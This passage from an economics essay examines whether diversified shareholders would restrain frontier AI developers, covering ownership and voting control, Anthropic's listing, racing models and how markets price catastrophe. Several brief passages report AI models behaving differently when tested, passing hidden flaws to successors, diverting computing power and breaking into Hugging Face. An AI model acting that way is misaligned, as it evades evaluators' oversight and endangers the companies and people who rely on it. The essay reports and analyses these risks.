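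Companies can also automate more than their owners would like. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) examines an industry in which dismissed workers stop buying from both their former employer and its rivals. Suppose ten companies share customers, and replacing a worker saves the employer $30,000 a year but costs the ten together $40,000 in lost profit. The employer bears only $4,000 of that loss, so it replaces the worker, although the group is $10,000 worse off. An investor who owns all ten would want less automation than each company chooses, for reasons unrelated to safety. Giving workers a share of profits restores only some of the lost spending, and a company acting alone does best by sharing nothing.

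Spending by richer shareholders would replace only some of what workers stop spending. In the calibration of *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, each extra dollar of AI wealth adds about 1.6 cents of consumer spending. At that rate, a $3 trillion rise in share values would add $48 billion, less than half of the $120 billion that workers lose every year.

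Governments may also take some of the gain. Trammell and Patel think a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme after full automation. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes both this claim and their prediction about labour's share. He wants to separate questions that their essay treats together, including how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax. Wear matters to investors because only the profit left after replacing old chips and robots counts as income.

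Chen models a leap that multiplies total consumption by ten but halves a typical household's. Redistributing the proceeds of a 30% tax on the winners would leave that household consuming 3.5 times as much as before the leap, even if 27% of the money raised were wasted. Diversified investors might accept such a tax, since they would still be far richer than before. The tax would also give workers a reason to support faster automation.

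Gordon thought layoffs might cause unrest. Such unrest would threaten profits more if machines replaced workers in most industries at once and governments did nothing.

Investors could lose much of this gain and still favor speed. If competition, taxes and unrest together took half of the $3.1 trillion, the whole-market break-even would fall from 9.4% to 4.9%. If they took nine-tenths, it would be about 1%, still three times the figure in the original example. An investor who considers only money would be as cautious as in that example only if shareholders outside the AI developer gained almost nothing from its speed.

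## Who owns and controls the frontier AI developers

Diversified investors can restrain an AI developer, or push it to move faster, only if they have enough votes to influence its decisions. In late 2026 they owned large stakes in several leading developers, but founders or foundations controlled all of them except Microsoft.

| Developer | Who owns the economic stake | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|
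| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, seven founders about 13%, the rest staff, funds and the public | Founders have 50.1% of the general vote; a trust elects four of seven directors |
| OpenAI (private) | Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation about 26%, the rest staff and other investors | The Foundation appoints the board |
| Alphabet (Google) | Mostly institutions; its two founders have roughly a tenth | The two founders, with just over half |
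| Meta | Mostly institutions; Mark Zuckerberg has about 13% | Zuckerberg, with about 60% |
| Microsoft | Mostly institutions, led by Vanguard and BlackRock | Nobody; each share has one vote |
| SpaceX (owns xAI) | Elon Musk has the largest stake; public shareholders since 2026 | Musk |
| DeepSeek (private, China) | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his associates | Liang |

The OpenAI figures date from its October 2025 reorganisation, and later funding rounds have reduced them. The information on DeepSeek comes from Chinese company records from early 2025.

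At Microsoft, the three biggest index fund managers hold roughly a fifth of the votes, and shareholders could replace the board by majority vote. But much of Microsoft's part in the AI race has been supplying money and computing power to OpenAI, whose board Microsoft cannot elect. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up daily management in 2019 but kept shares that carry ten votes each, so no shareholder proposal can pass if both oppose it.

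OpenAI does not plan to list its shares before 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX's record debut*. Its controlling shareholder is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted in 2025, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. Neither Gordon nor Alexander asks for a rule that strong. However, the company's and the Foundation's boards had nearly the same members at the time of the reorganisation, and the Foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares. Its wealth is therefore concentrated like that of a founder, whose break-even probability of disaster was about 9% in the earlier example, rather than diversified like a pension fund's. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI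 asked for looser terms should its structure get in the way of a well-priced listing.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026, although New York City had asked for a delay, and became the first specialist frontier developer to sell shares to the public. It priced the shares at $83. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) reports a final offering of 1.127 billion shares. Anthropic received $91.6 billion, and existing shareholders who sold received $1.9 billion. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale.

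Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the company's five classes of common share. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Amazon, Google and other business partners hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but no ordinary vote, and which generally become Class A shares if the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. Staff other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. The other two classes each consist of a single share with no claim on profits. The founders' company holds the Class F share, which gives them their majority of the general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

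The reported holdings of Amazon and Google imply that about 13 billion shares have a claim on profits and that more than 5 billion of these have no vote. The seven founders own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some options. This gives them nearly a quarter of the 49.9% of votes left to Class A. Together with the Class F share, which they control, they have roughly 60% of all votes. If one index fund had bought every share in the public offering, it would have about 7%. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic telling buyers of Class A shares that they cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote". Protos also notes that a majority of the founders directs the Class F share, so any four of them can decide how it votes.

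The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. The trust has five trustee seats, one of them vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus, and the existing trustees choose new trustees, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The trust gained its board majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston. Narasimhan now sits on the board's two-member safety and risk committee.

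Since the trust has no economic stake, its members gain nothing as shareholders when the company takes a risk. They are therefore better placed than founders to insist on caution, though they may not do so. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and he reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule it if employees support them. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so outside shareholders would need more than one annual election to replace most of them, even if they had the votes.

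Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. This may show that they care less about money than most founders do. But a charity that holds only Anthropic shares has the same financial incentives around risk as a founder who does.

### What the prospectus tells buyers about safety

Anthropic devoted about 80 of the 261 pages in the main text of its prospectus to risk and 48 to describing its business, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. The company warns that models may notice when it is testing them, which limits how well it can judge their safety, and that some abilities may come to light only after a model's release has led to a serious accident. CBS News adds that models that help to build their successors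 could pass on flaws that people would find hard to detect or correct. Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, since shareholders find it harder to sue over a loss if the prospectus mentioned the risk. Even so, Wang and Soni know of few if any companies that have warned investors about human extinction.

Anthropic also warns buyers in its prospectus that safety may cost them money. Under its governance structure, it says, the company may make choices that cost shareholders money, even over the long run, and Class A shares could lose value as a result. It describes safety work as resource-intensive, with unclear returns. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety. But Anthropic also says it believes the market will reward trustworthy AI. If that is right, a prudent board running the company to increase its value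 would choose the same precautions, at no loss to shareholders. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, in The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO*, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

Chief executive Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that new systems are safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure (quoted in News, *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut*, 2026). The prospectus is harder to reconcile with a long delay, because it calls a continuous, overlapping series of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Anthropic also released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published his September essay calling on the industry to pace itself.

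Anthropic could afford to pause for some months, but a pause of several years would leave it paying for computers it had ordered in expectation of much larger sales. According to Zinner, the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the two share sales, and it owes $70.7 billion on computing and other contracts in the year from September 2026, so the proceeds alone could cover that year's bills. But those bills are part of roughly $900 billion in commitments over many years, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion.

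### Owning a share of a rival

Several companies that compete to sell AI also own parts of one another. Google develops its own Gemini models, owns 13.4% of Anthropic, and has owned part of SpaceX since 2015. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI and bought Anthropic shares in a private sale. Amazon and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

In theory these holdings should soften competition. Hansen and Lott's argument about diversified shareholders says as much, and O'Brien and Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, supplied the formula that later research has mostly used. They assume that managers serve their shareholders in proportion to each one's control over the company. A company then acts as if it valued each dollar of a rival's profit at some fraction *w* of a dollar of its own:

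*w* = (sum over shareholders of control × stake in the rival) / (sum over shareholders of control × stake in this company)

Suppose ten investors each hold 10% of a developer, with equal control, and one of them also holds 10% of a rival. The numerator is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, and the denominator is ten times as much, so *w* is 0.1. If thousands of small savers replace the other nine investors, each saver's control multiplied by their stake is close to zero. *w* then rises almost to 1, which implies that the company will value the rival's profit almost as much as its own. This assumes that managers listen to one investor with a tenth of the votes and ignore everyone else, which many economists doubt.

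When a founder has control, the formula reduces to the founder's stake in the rival divided by the founder's stake in the company, which is about zero for Zuckerberg. Index funds own much of both Meta and Alphabet, but on this theory that should not make Meta compete any less. Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic have no ordinary vote, so they also add nothing to *w* at Anthropic.

Google's stake in Anthropic does matter for how Google behaves. If Google wins a sale that would have brought Anthropic $100 in profit, its stake loses $13.40, which is a weak reason to hold back. The stake was worth about 4% of Alphabet's market value just before Anthropic's listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, and Amazon's stake was worth about 5% of Amazon's market value.

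Most of the argument over whether common ownership has any effect concerns American airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu's *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) compared fares on the same routes as the airlines' shareholders changed. It estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. To rule out other explanations, it also examined BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays' fund management business, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to air travel.

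Critics have focused on the measure used by Azar and his co-authors, which combines ownership with each airline's share of passengers on a route. A change in demand can move fares and passenger shares together, producing a link unrelated to shareholders. In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) separated the two parts and found that market shares, not ownership, produced the result. They also showed that the result was sensitive to how much control researchers attribute to shareholders while an airline is bankrupt. Azar and his co-authors have defended their findings against earlier critics, and economists have not settled the matter. Airlines are also a favourable case for the theory, because no founder can outvote the funds. If the effect is doubtful there, investors have less reason to expect it at Meta or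 SpaceX, where founders hold voting control.

### Enmity in a race

Less rivalry might also make a disaster less likely. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), models several teams trying to be first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

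A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as disaster, and if *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins.

If the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*, the leader can set its safety level as high as *d*/*e*, where *e* is enmity. Above that level, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. Halving the enmity doubles safety to 0.2. Once enmity is no larger than the lead, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and his co-authors also find that adding teams can raise the danger, and that teams can take more risks when they know more about each other's progress.

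If teams cared only about money, a developer that put a weight of *w* on its rival's profit, as in economists' models, would have an enmity of 1 − *w*. Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic would lower its enmity towards Anthropic from 1 to 0.87. If Google led by 0.1, its safety level would rise from 10% to 11.5%. Full common ownership, with *w* equal to 1, would reduce enmity to 0 and end the race.

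Owners' other wealth matters too, because a disaster would destroy it whoever won. Let *B* be the value of that wealth divided by the value of the prize for winning. Enmity then becomes (1 − *w*)/(1 + *B*). For the founder in the earlier example, the prize was $100 billion and the existing company was worth $1 trillion, so *B* is 10 and enmity is about 0.09. With a lead of 0.1, that founder would choose complete safety. For an investor with a slice of the whole market, *B* is about 300, and the reason to race almost disappears even if the investor owns no share in the rival.

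This changes if coming second would ruin the founder's existing company. That company would then be part of the prize, *B* would be zero, and enmity would be 1 again. Mowshowitz finds such a claim in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company says it expects its business to lose to rivals unless its models learn to build better models. A developer who believes this will accept dangers they would refuse if coming second only meant lower sales.

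### Suppliers that own shares

Five of the seven companies in Anthropic's private share sale already sell it chips or computing power, directly or through partners, according to Zinner. The other two, Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC, supply the industry. Anthropic will pay Amazon, which did not take part in that sale, at least $110 billion for computing between 2026 and 2036. It has also agreed to pay SpaceX, a direct rival, up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

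Under common-ownership theory, a shareholder in two developers should oppose an expensive contest between them, but a shareholder that also supplies them can profit from it. Suppose each developer spends an extra $10 billion on computing to take customers from the other, and both end up with the same customers as before. A shareholder with 14.6% of each loses $2.9 billion. If it also sold them the computing and kept a third of the price as profit, it would earn $6.7 billion, for a net gain of $3.8 billion. If a shareholder supplies all the extra computing, it gains from the contest whenever its profit margin is larger than its ownership stake. If it supplies half, its margin must be more than twice its stake.

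Amazon's cloud business has earned an operating margin of about a third in recent years, more than twice Amazon's percentage stake in Anthropic. Nvidia's margins are higher than Amazon's, and its $10 billion purchase gave it less than 1% of Anthropic. Both companies therefore probably gain more from the developers' spending on their products than they lose as shareholders when that spending is wasted.

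Some of the contracts reward expansion directly. AMD, another chipmaker, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts, which also cover late rent and the conditions for drawing loans, give suppliers rights that their shares do not. He has no evidence that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

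Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 shows that an investor can have great influence without controlling the board. Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff got him back in five days, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Anthropic's chief lawyer told worried investors that the same could not happen there. Anthropic's Class N shares give its partners no general vote, but the company still depends on them for computing.

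Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip supplier Nvidia, also dismissed the developers' fears as a distraction after Amodei called for a slower pace, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors*. He added that laboratories unable to contain their experiments should be shut down. His remarks fit Nvidia's interest in selling chips, but people with nothing to sell have said the same.

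Universal owners have more voting power over the suppliers than over the developers. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Broadcom and AMD have ordinary shares with one vote each, and index funds are among their largest shareholders. Those funds could ask the suppliers to attach safety conditions to loans and computing contracts, but the suppliers would then risk some of their most profitable sales. Universal owners also share in the suppliers' profits, so they recover part of the money that two competing developers waste on chips. This makes their interest in ending the race weaker than the developers' losses alone suggest.

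Index investors already had an indirect stake in Anthropic before it listed. Based on Amazon's and Alphabet's holdings after the listing, a fund with 1% of each company would indirectly own about 0.28% of Anthropic but have no votes in it. In the earlier example, the fund's break-even probability of disaster would be about 0.1%, compared with zero for an investor who owned none of the developer. Some large funds also invested directly. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, had put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

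### When rivals continue

Chinese developers are even harder for foreign shareholders to influence. DeepSeek grew out of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, and no index fund can buy its shares. Global funds do own shares in Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but a partnership of its senior managers can nominate most of the board. China's government can also direct either company through regulation, whoever owns it.

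The race model helps show what one careful developer could achieve. Suppose the developer leads its only rival by 0.1 and enmity is 1. In an ordinary race, its safety level would be 0.1. If it insists on 0.5 instead, the rival can overtake it with any safety level below 0.4. Since the rival also wants to survive, it chooses just under 0.4. The careful developer loses the race, but the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 10% to almost 40%.

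If there is also a third developer, 0.05 behind the second, then when the leader holds back, the other two race each other. The second can choose a safety level of only 0.05 without falling behind the third, so the leader's restraint halves the chance of avoiding disaster. This is Anthropic's stated worry about pausing alone. The result depends on the leader having close competitors, and it assumes that they all believe in the danger. A rival that thought its AI harmless would choose no safety at all, with or without a third developer.

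The model leaves out ways a careful developer might influence the others. Its precautions could give regulators a standard to copy, and researchers who care about safety might prefer to work there. The race in the model also ends with a single victory, whereas real developers have released one model after another, so a company that falls behind may catch up. Based on evidence from late 2026, however, a pension fund that wanted every leading developer to slow down would have to persuade Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's founders, the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and trustees, and the owner of DeepSeek, because it could not outvote any of them.

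## How much of a catastrophe reaches an investor's portfolio

Investors with enough votes to restrain a developer would still need a reason to use them. How strong their financial reason is depends on their internalised share, the fraction of the harm that they would bear themselves. Suppose a disaster costs the world $1 trillion, of which listed companies lose $200 billion. An investor who owns 1% of every listed company loses $2 billion, so its internalised share is 0.2%.

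As in the break-even calculation, the investor's 1% stake cancels out when the investor weighs a developer's profit against damage to other companies, because it applies to both. The stake does matter when the investor pays for research or a campaign, because other shareholders get 99% of the benefit without paying. An asset manager keeps even less of the benefit, because its fee is a small percentage of the money it manages.

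### Tallarita's study of index funds and climate change

Portfolio primacy is the view that large fund managers will raise the value of clients' whole portfolios, even at the expense of individual companies. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) examined whether this would lead BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street to fight climate change, and concluded that people should expect very little from portfolio primacy.

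He began with the emitters that index funds can influence. Listed companies accounted for only 30% of the emissions of the 224 largest fossil fuel producers, and many of these listed companies have an owner who can resist the funds. Among the 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a broad world share index, those with an insider who owned more than 20% of the shares made up 61% of the total market value, and 94% outside the United States, Canada and Britain. Like Zuckerberg at Meta, such insiders often have much of their wealth in a single company.

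Tallarita then estimated how much of the damage the funds bear. He took BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds (funds that investors buy and sell like shares), which held $1.4 trillion, and traced where the companies in them earn their revenue. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people and 15% of its output, but supplied only 8% of that revenue. Poorer countries are also more vulnerable to climate change. In the estimates he used, India and Africa together bear more than half of the global cost and the United States bears less than 1%. He calculated that the funds bear less than half the damage they would bear if their companies' revenue were spread across the world in proportion to output. Other estimates put the American share of the global cost at 11%, which would narrow the gap somewhat.

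The calculation also overstates how much of the damage reaches the funds, because it assumes that companies bear all the costs in the places where they sell. Subsistence farmers and family firms are not in any index, and companies do not pay for most of the illness and death that climate change causes. Large companies can also protect themselves without protecting anyone else, for instance by moving their offices away from the coast. An index fund gains as much from such a move as from a measure that protects the whole town.

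These findings undermine Condon's calculation for the oil companies, which assumed that BlackRock's share of the benefit matched its share of the world economy. With only half that share of the benefit, BlackRock would lose money even if no other producer replaced the oil that Exxon and Chevron left in the ground.

Investors also give less weight to the distant future than most climate economists recommend. Suppose a fund that owns 1% of the economy could prevent $1 trillion of damage in 2100. At a discount rate of 2%, which most experts in one survey found acceptable, the fund should pay up to about $2.2 billion in 2023. At 7%, a typical long-run return on shares, it should pay only $55 million. Tallarita says nobody knows exactly which rate the stock market applies to climate damage, but he thinks 7% is closer than 2%.

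His last objection is that one manager runs many funds with different interests. He simulated a cut in emissions that would take $1 trillion off the value of oil companies and add $1.2 trillion to the value of all other companies. State Street's S&P 500 fund would gain $2.6 billion. Its energy fund, one sixteenth the size, would lose $4.2 billion, because the losses fall on a few companies while the gains are spread over thousands. If larger companies gained less in proportion to their size, most of the twenty funds he examined would lose, even though the market as a whole would gain.

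Some evidence suggests that companies cut emissions after the three managers increase their holdings. Tallarita thinks expected regulation, client demand and social pressure explain such behaviour better than portfolio gains do. He also worries that faith in fund managers could weaken support for climate laws. In the one experiment he cites, reading about private climate initiatives made conservatives and moderates more willing to cut emissions in general, but less willing to back some kinds of regulation.

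### What carries over to AI

Tallarita's finding about insiders applies even more strongly to AI, since founders or foundations control nearly every frontier developer. His point about self-protection also applies. A bank can build a separate backup network or hire better security staff, and an index fund may find it cheaper to encourage these measures than to slow down the developers. Small suppliers and hospitals would remain exposed.

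His finding about geography depends on the type of disaster. A cyberattack would probably do the most damage in rich countries, where companies and households rely most on networked computers. The thirty BlackRock funds drew 66% of their companies' revenue from North America and Europe, which produce 51% of the world's output. If an attack hit only those regions and hurt companies in proportion to their sales, the funds would bear about 1.3 times their fair share of companies' losses. If a pandemic were worst in countries with few hospitals, the funds would bear less than their fair share.

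Discounting matters much less if the danger is near. A 2% discount rate gives damage in 2100 forty times as much weight as a 7% rate does, but it gives damage five years away only 1.3 times as much. Most of this objection therefore doesn't apply to people who expect dangerous AI within a decade, though it still applies to investors who expect it much later.

In one respect, AI is a harder case than climate change. Oil companies made up less than 3% of State Street's S&P 500 fund, so a 10% fall in their shares would cost it about 0.3%, and the other companies would need to gain only 0.3% to make up for it. Khomyn estimated that about 44% of an S&P 500 fund depends on how well AI does. If restraint on AI cut the value of those shares by 10%, the fund would lose 4.4%, and its other shares would have to rise by almost 8% to make up for it. An energy fund lost money in the oil simulation, but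 restraint on AI could cause losses for an ordinary index fund.

### Three sizes of disaster

In the earlier example, a disaster wiped out $30 trillion of share value, which was one sixth of the total harm. This fraction depends on the kind of disaster. The figures below are invented, except for the $150 trillion value of the world share market, which is rounded.

In the first case, AI agents shut down payment systems, ports and hospitals across North America and Europe for several weeks. Lost output and repairs cost $800 billion. The shutdown also kills 20,000 people whom hospitals cannot treat. Their deaths add $200 billion to the loss if each life is worth $10 million, the value the investor in an earlier example put on her own. If listed companies bear a quarter of the $800 billion, which is roughly the proportion they contributed to American output in 2019, they lose $200 billion. That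 is 0.13% of the world share market, and share prices often move by more than that in a day. An investor with $500,000 in shares would lose about $670.

Specialists would regard much smaller losses as catastrophic. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI risk experts whose examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Even if listed companies bore the whole $100 billion, the world share market would fall by only 0.07%.

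In the second case, criminals use AI to create a pathogen that kills 20 million people and costs $12 trillion in lost output. If listed companies again bear a quarter of the lost output, share values fall by $3 trillion, or 2%. Most of the victims would be in poorer countries, for which economists conventionally use a lower value of life. At $1 million each, the deaths add $20 trillion to the harm, and the fall in share values is 9% of the total. At $10 million each, it is 1.4%. The choice of value changes neither the harm to the victims nor the loss to the portfolio.

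Actual prices may fall further than this and recover long before the harm ends. The S&P 500 fell by about a third in five weeks early in 2020 as covid-19 spread. Helped by government support, it passed its previous peak in August, before most of the pandemic's deaths had occurred. A pension fund that pays its members until they die would owe less after a pandemic that mainly killed old people.

Insurers' accounts treat death in a similar way. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an exercise that the American government set for insurers, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and the medical expenses of people at work in the area. Those categories leave out deaths and injuries among people who were at home.

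In the third case, everyone dies. Shareholders cannot lose more than they own, so their financial loss stops at $150 trillion, the same as if every listed company went bankrupt and nobody died. If each life is valued at $1 million, the deaths of 8 billion people are a loss of $8,000 trillion. The shareholders' loss is then about 2% of the total harm, and no investors would be left to bear it.

The table gives break-even probabilities for the developer that can gain $100 billion by skipping a safety measure, assuming it gets none of this gain if the disaster happens.

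| Disaster | Total harm | Fall in share values | Break-even, whole share market | Break-even, the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | $1 trillion | $0.2 trillion | 33% | 9% |
| Pandemic | $32 trillion | $3 trillion | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Extinction | $8,000 trillion | $150 trillion | 0.07% | 0.001% |

An investor who owned the whole share market would accept less risk as the disaster grew, but the public's tolerance would fall faster. This owner would accept nearly four times as much risk as the public for the cyberattack, about ten times as much for the pandemic, and more than fifty times as much for extinction. An owner who counted only money would accept a one-in-1,500 chance of human extinction in exchange for $100 billion.

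### Why market prices may not show a risk of extinction

Gordon points out that share prices rise as soon as a feared disaster becomes less likely, which may offer a way around the cap on losses. Suppose shares pay out 4% of their value each year and the market comes to expect a 0.1% chance of extinction every year. If investors demand an extra 0.1% annual return to compensate, share prices should fall by about 2.4%, or $3.7 trillion. Removing the danger would restore that value only if prices had already fallen to reflect it.

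The best place to look for such fears may be the bond market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. Borrowers must then offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation) to attract lenders. People who expect to be much richer also save less, so AI that speeds up growth should have the same effect. The simplest version of their argument is a standard formula:

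*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience (including their chance of dying), *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With *ρ* at 1%, *g* at 1% and *σ* at 1, the interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. A 1% annual chance of extinction with no change in growth would raise the rate from 2% to about 3%.

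Share prices are less useful for this purpose. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount them, so prices could move either way. Extinction risk would push share prices down, but hopes of rapid growth might hide the fall.

Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and forecasts for 89 countries and found that real interest rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth. In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They suggested that either transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) is unlikely to arrive in that time, or markets are badly underestimating it.

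A third possibility is that the link between expected growth and interest rates is weak. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues in reply that economic growth can take different forms, so expecting more of it need not raise interest rates. Chow and colleagues accept that if growth takes the form of new products that people badly want, a richer population might still be eager to save. Neither point affects the risk of extinction, which should raise interest rates whatever form growth takes.

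The extinction half of the argument depends more on how people behave and trade. Someone who fears extinction but isn't sure of it may keep saving, because savings are useful only if the world survives. Traders who think the market underrates the danger could bet that bond yields will rise, but they profit only if other investors come to agree with them while there is still time to spend the money. Professional investors normally correct prices because they make money by doing so, but here they would make nothing if extinction came before other investors changed their minds.

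In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how US government bond yields moved around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek released major models. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still lower 15 trading days later. In their model, extinction and limitless abundance affect bond prices in the same way, because bond payments are useless to people who are dead or already have everything they want. We therefore can't tell from a change in yields which outcome investors have in mind.

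If the new models had made investors more afraid of extinction, yields should have risen, not fallen. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that a typical release led investors to expect slower growth, a lower chance of extinction or abundance, or both. If only the chance of extinction or abundance changed, investors lowered their estimate of the combined annual chance by about 0.13 percentage points per release. Yields began to move before the releases, possibly because some outsiders had early access, and the release dates may have coincided with other economic news. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. They suggest that bond investors respond to AI, but not that fear of extinction was growing.

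### How long investors hold their shares

An investor's horizon matters most when share prices don't reflect a risk. Suppose a developer's decision adds a 0.1% chance of disaster in each of the next ten years. If buyers know this, the share price falls immediately, and an investor who plans to sell next year loses as much as one who plans to hold for a decade. If buyers ignore it, the short-term investor is exposed only to the first year's 0.1% chance, while the long-term investor is exposed to about 1%. Profits from releasing a model early arrive within months, so the short-term investor collects much of the gain and leaves most of the risk to whoever buys the shares.

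Holding shares for decades should make index funds more careful, but few of their savers are thinking about the end of the century, and even a perfectly patient investor gives it little weight. If dividends grow steadily and prices equal 25 years' dividends, only about 14% of a share's value comes from payments more than 50 years away. An extinction that was certain to happen in 50 years would therefore lower share prices today by only about 14%, even though it would kill some of today's pension savers.

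### Pricing a danger without reducing it

Even if investors priced the danger correctly, companies could still take too much risk. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* models a market in which AI agents that divert computing power make a shared loss more likely. Each investor knows how likely the loss is and pays less for AI capacity because of it, but treats that probability as fixed, since one company's purchases hardly change it.

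Suppose a shared loss would cost each of 1,000 companies $1 billion, and a company that buys more AI capacity raises the chance of that loss by one in 10,000. The purchase adds an expected loss of $100,000 for that company and $100 million for all the companies combined. The company will therefore go ahead for any profit above $100,000, while an investor who owns all 1,000 companies would want a profit of at least $100 million. Under the model's main assumptions, people are better off if all companies cut capacity slightly at the same time, and a universal owner could ask for roughly that.

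However, the model also contains an example in which companies in one industry buy too little AI, because more capacity there would encourage AI agents in another industry to do useful work. An owner who pressed every industry to cut back might make this economy riskier. Requiring more checks on AI agents is not always enough, because if all companies check more but keep the same capacity, wages rise, useful work by AI becomes less profitable, and part of the benefit disappears. Moving money from new capacity into checks works better. These conclusions are theoretical, and the only attempt to quantify them used answers from AI models, according to which the shared risk was so far adding little to the problem.

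Investors who want to act on this need to know which companies are exposed. Saeri and colleagues searched 539 public documents from 200 large listed companies for acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. The sample was the 100 largest companies in the world and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. Among the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none of the risks, and the researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. Companies wrote most often about familiar problems such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Almost none mentioned competitive pressure to release AI at the expense of safety, which experts ranked among the most dangerous risks. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment (AI pursuing the wrong goals).

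A company's reports may overstate or understate what it does to manage a risk. The researchers collected the documents early in 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, and the sample left out developers that were still private, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's prospectus, which warns about human extinction, would have been a striking exception. But a fund manager trying to estimate how an AI disaster would affect the other companies in the portfolio would have found little useful information in those companies' reports.

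Investors have some reason to ask for better reports. When Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% compared with similar European ones, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. But emissions are easier to report than the chance of an AI disaster. Carpenter and colleagues argue that analysts cannot assign probabilities to AI catastrophes when they have not yet thought of many of the things that could go wrong. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios, that a separate group of insurance specialists estimate the likelihood and cost of each, and that both repeat this regularly. Funds could pay for this work jointly. It would give them a better estimate of the losses their companies face, but they would have to request an estimate of deaths separately.

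## What the law lets pension trustees and fund managers do

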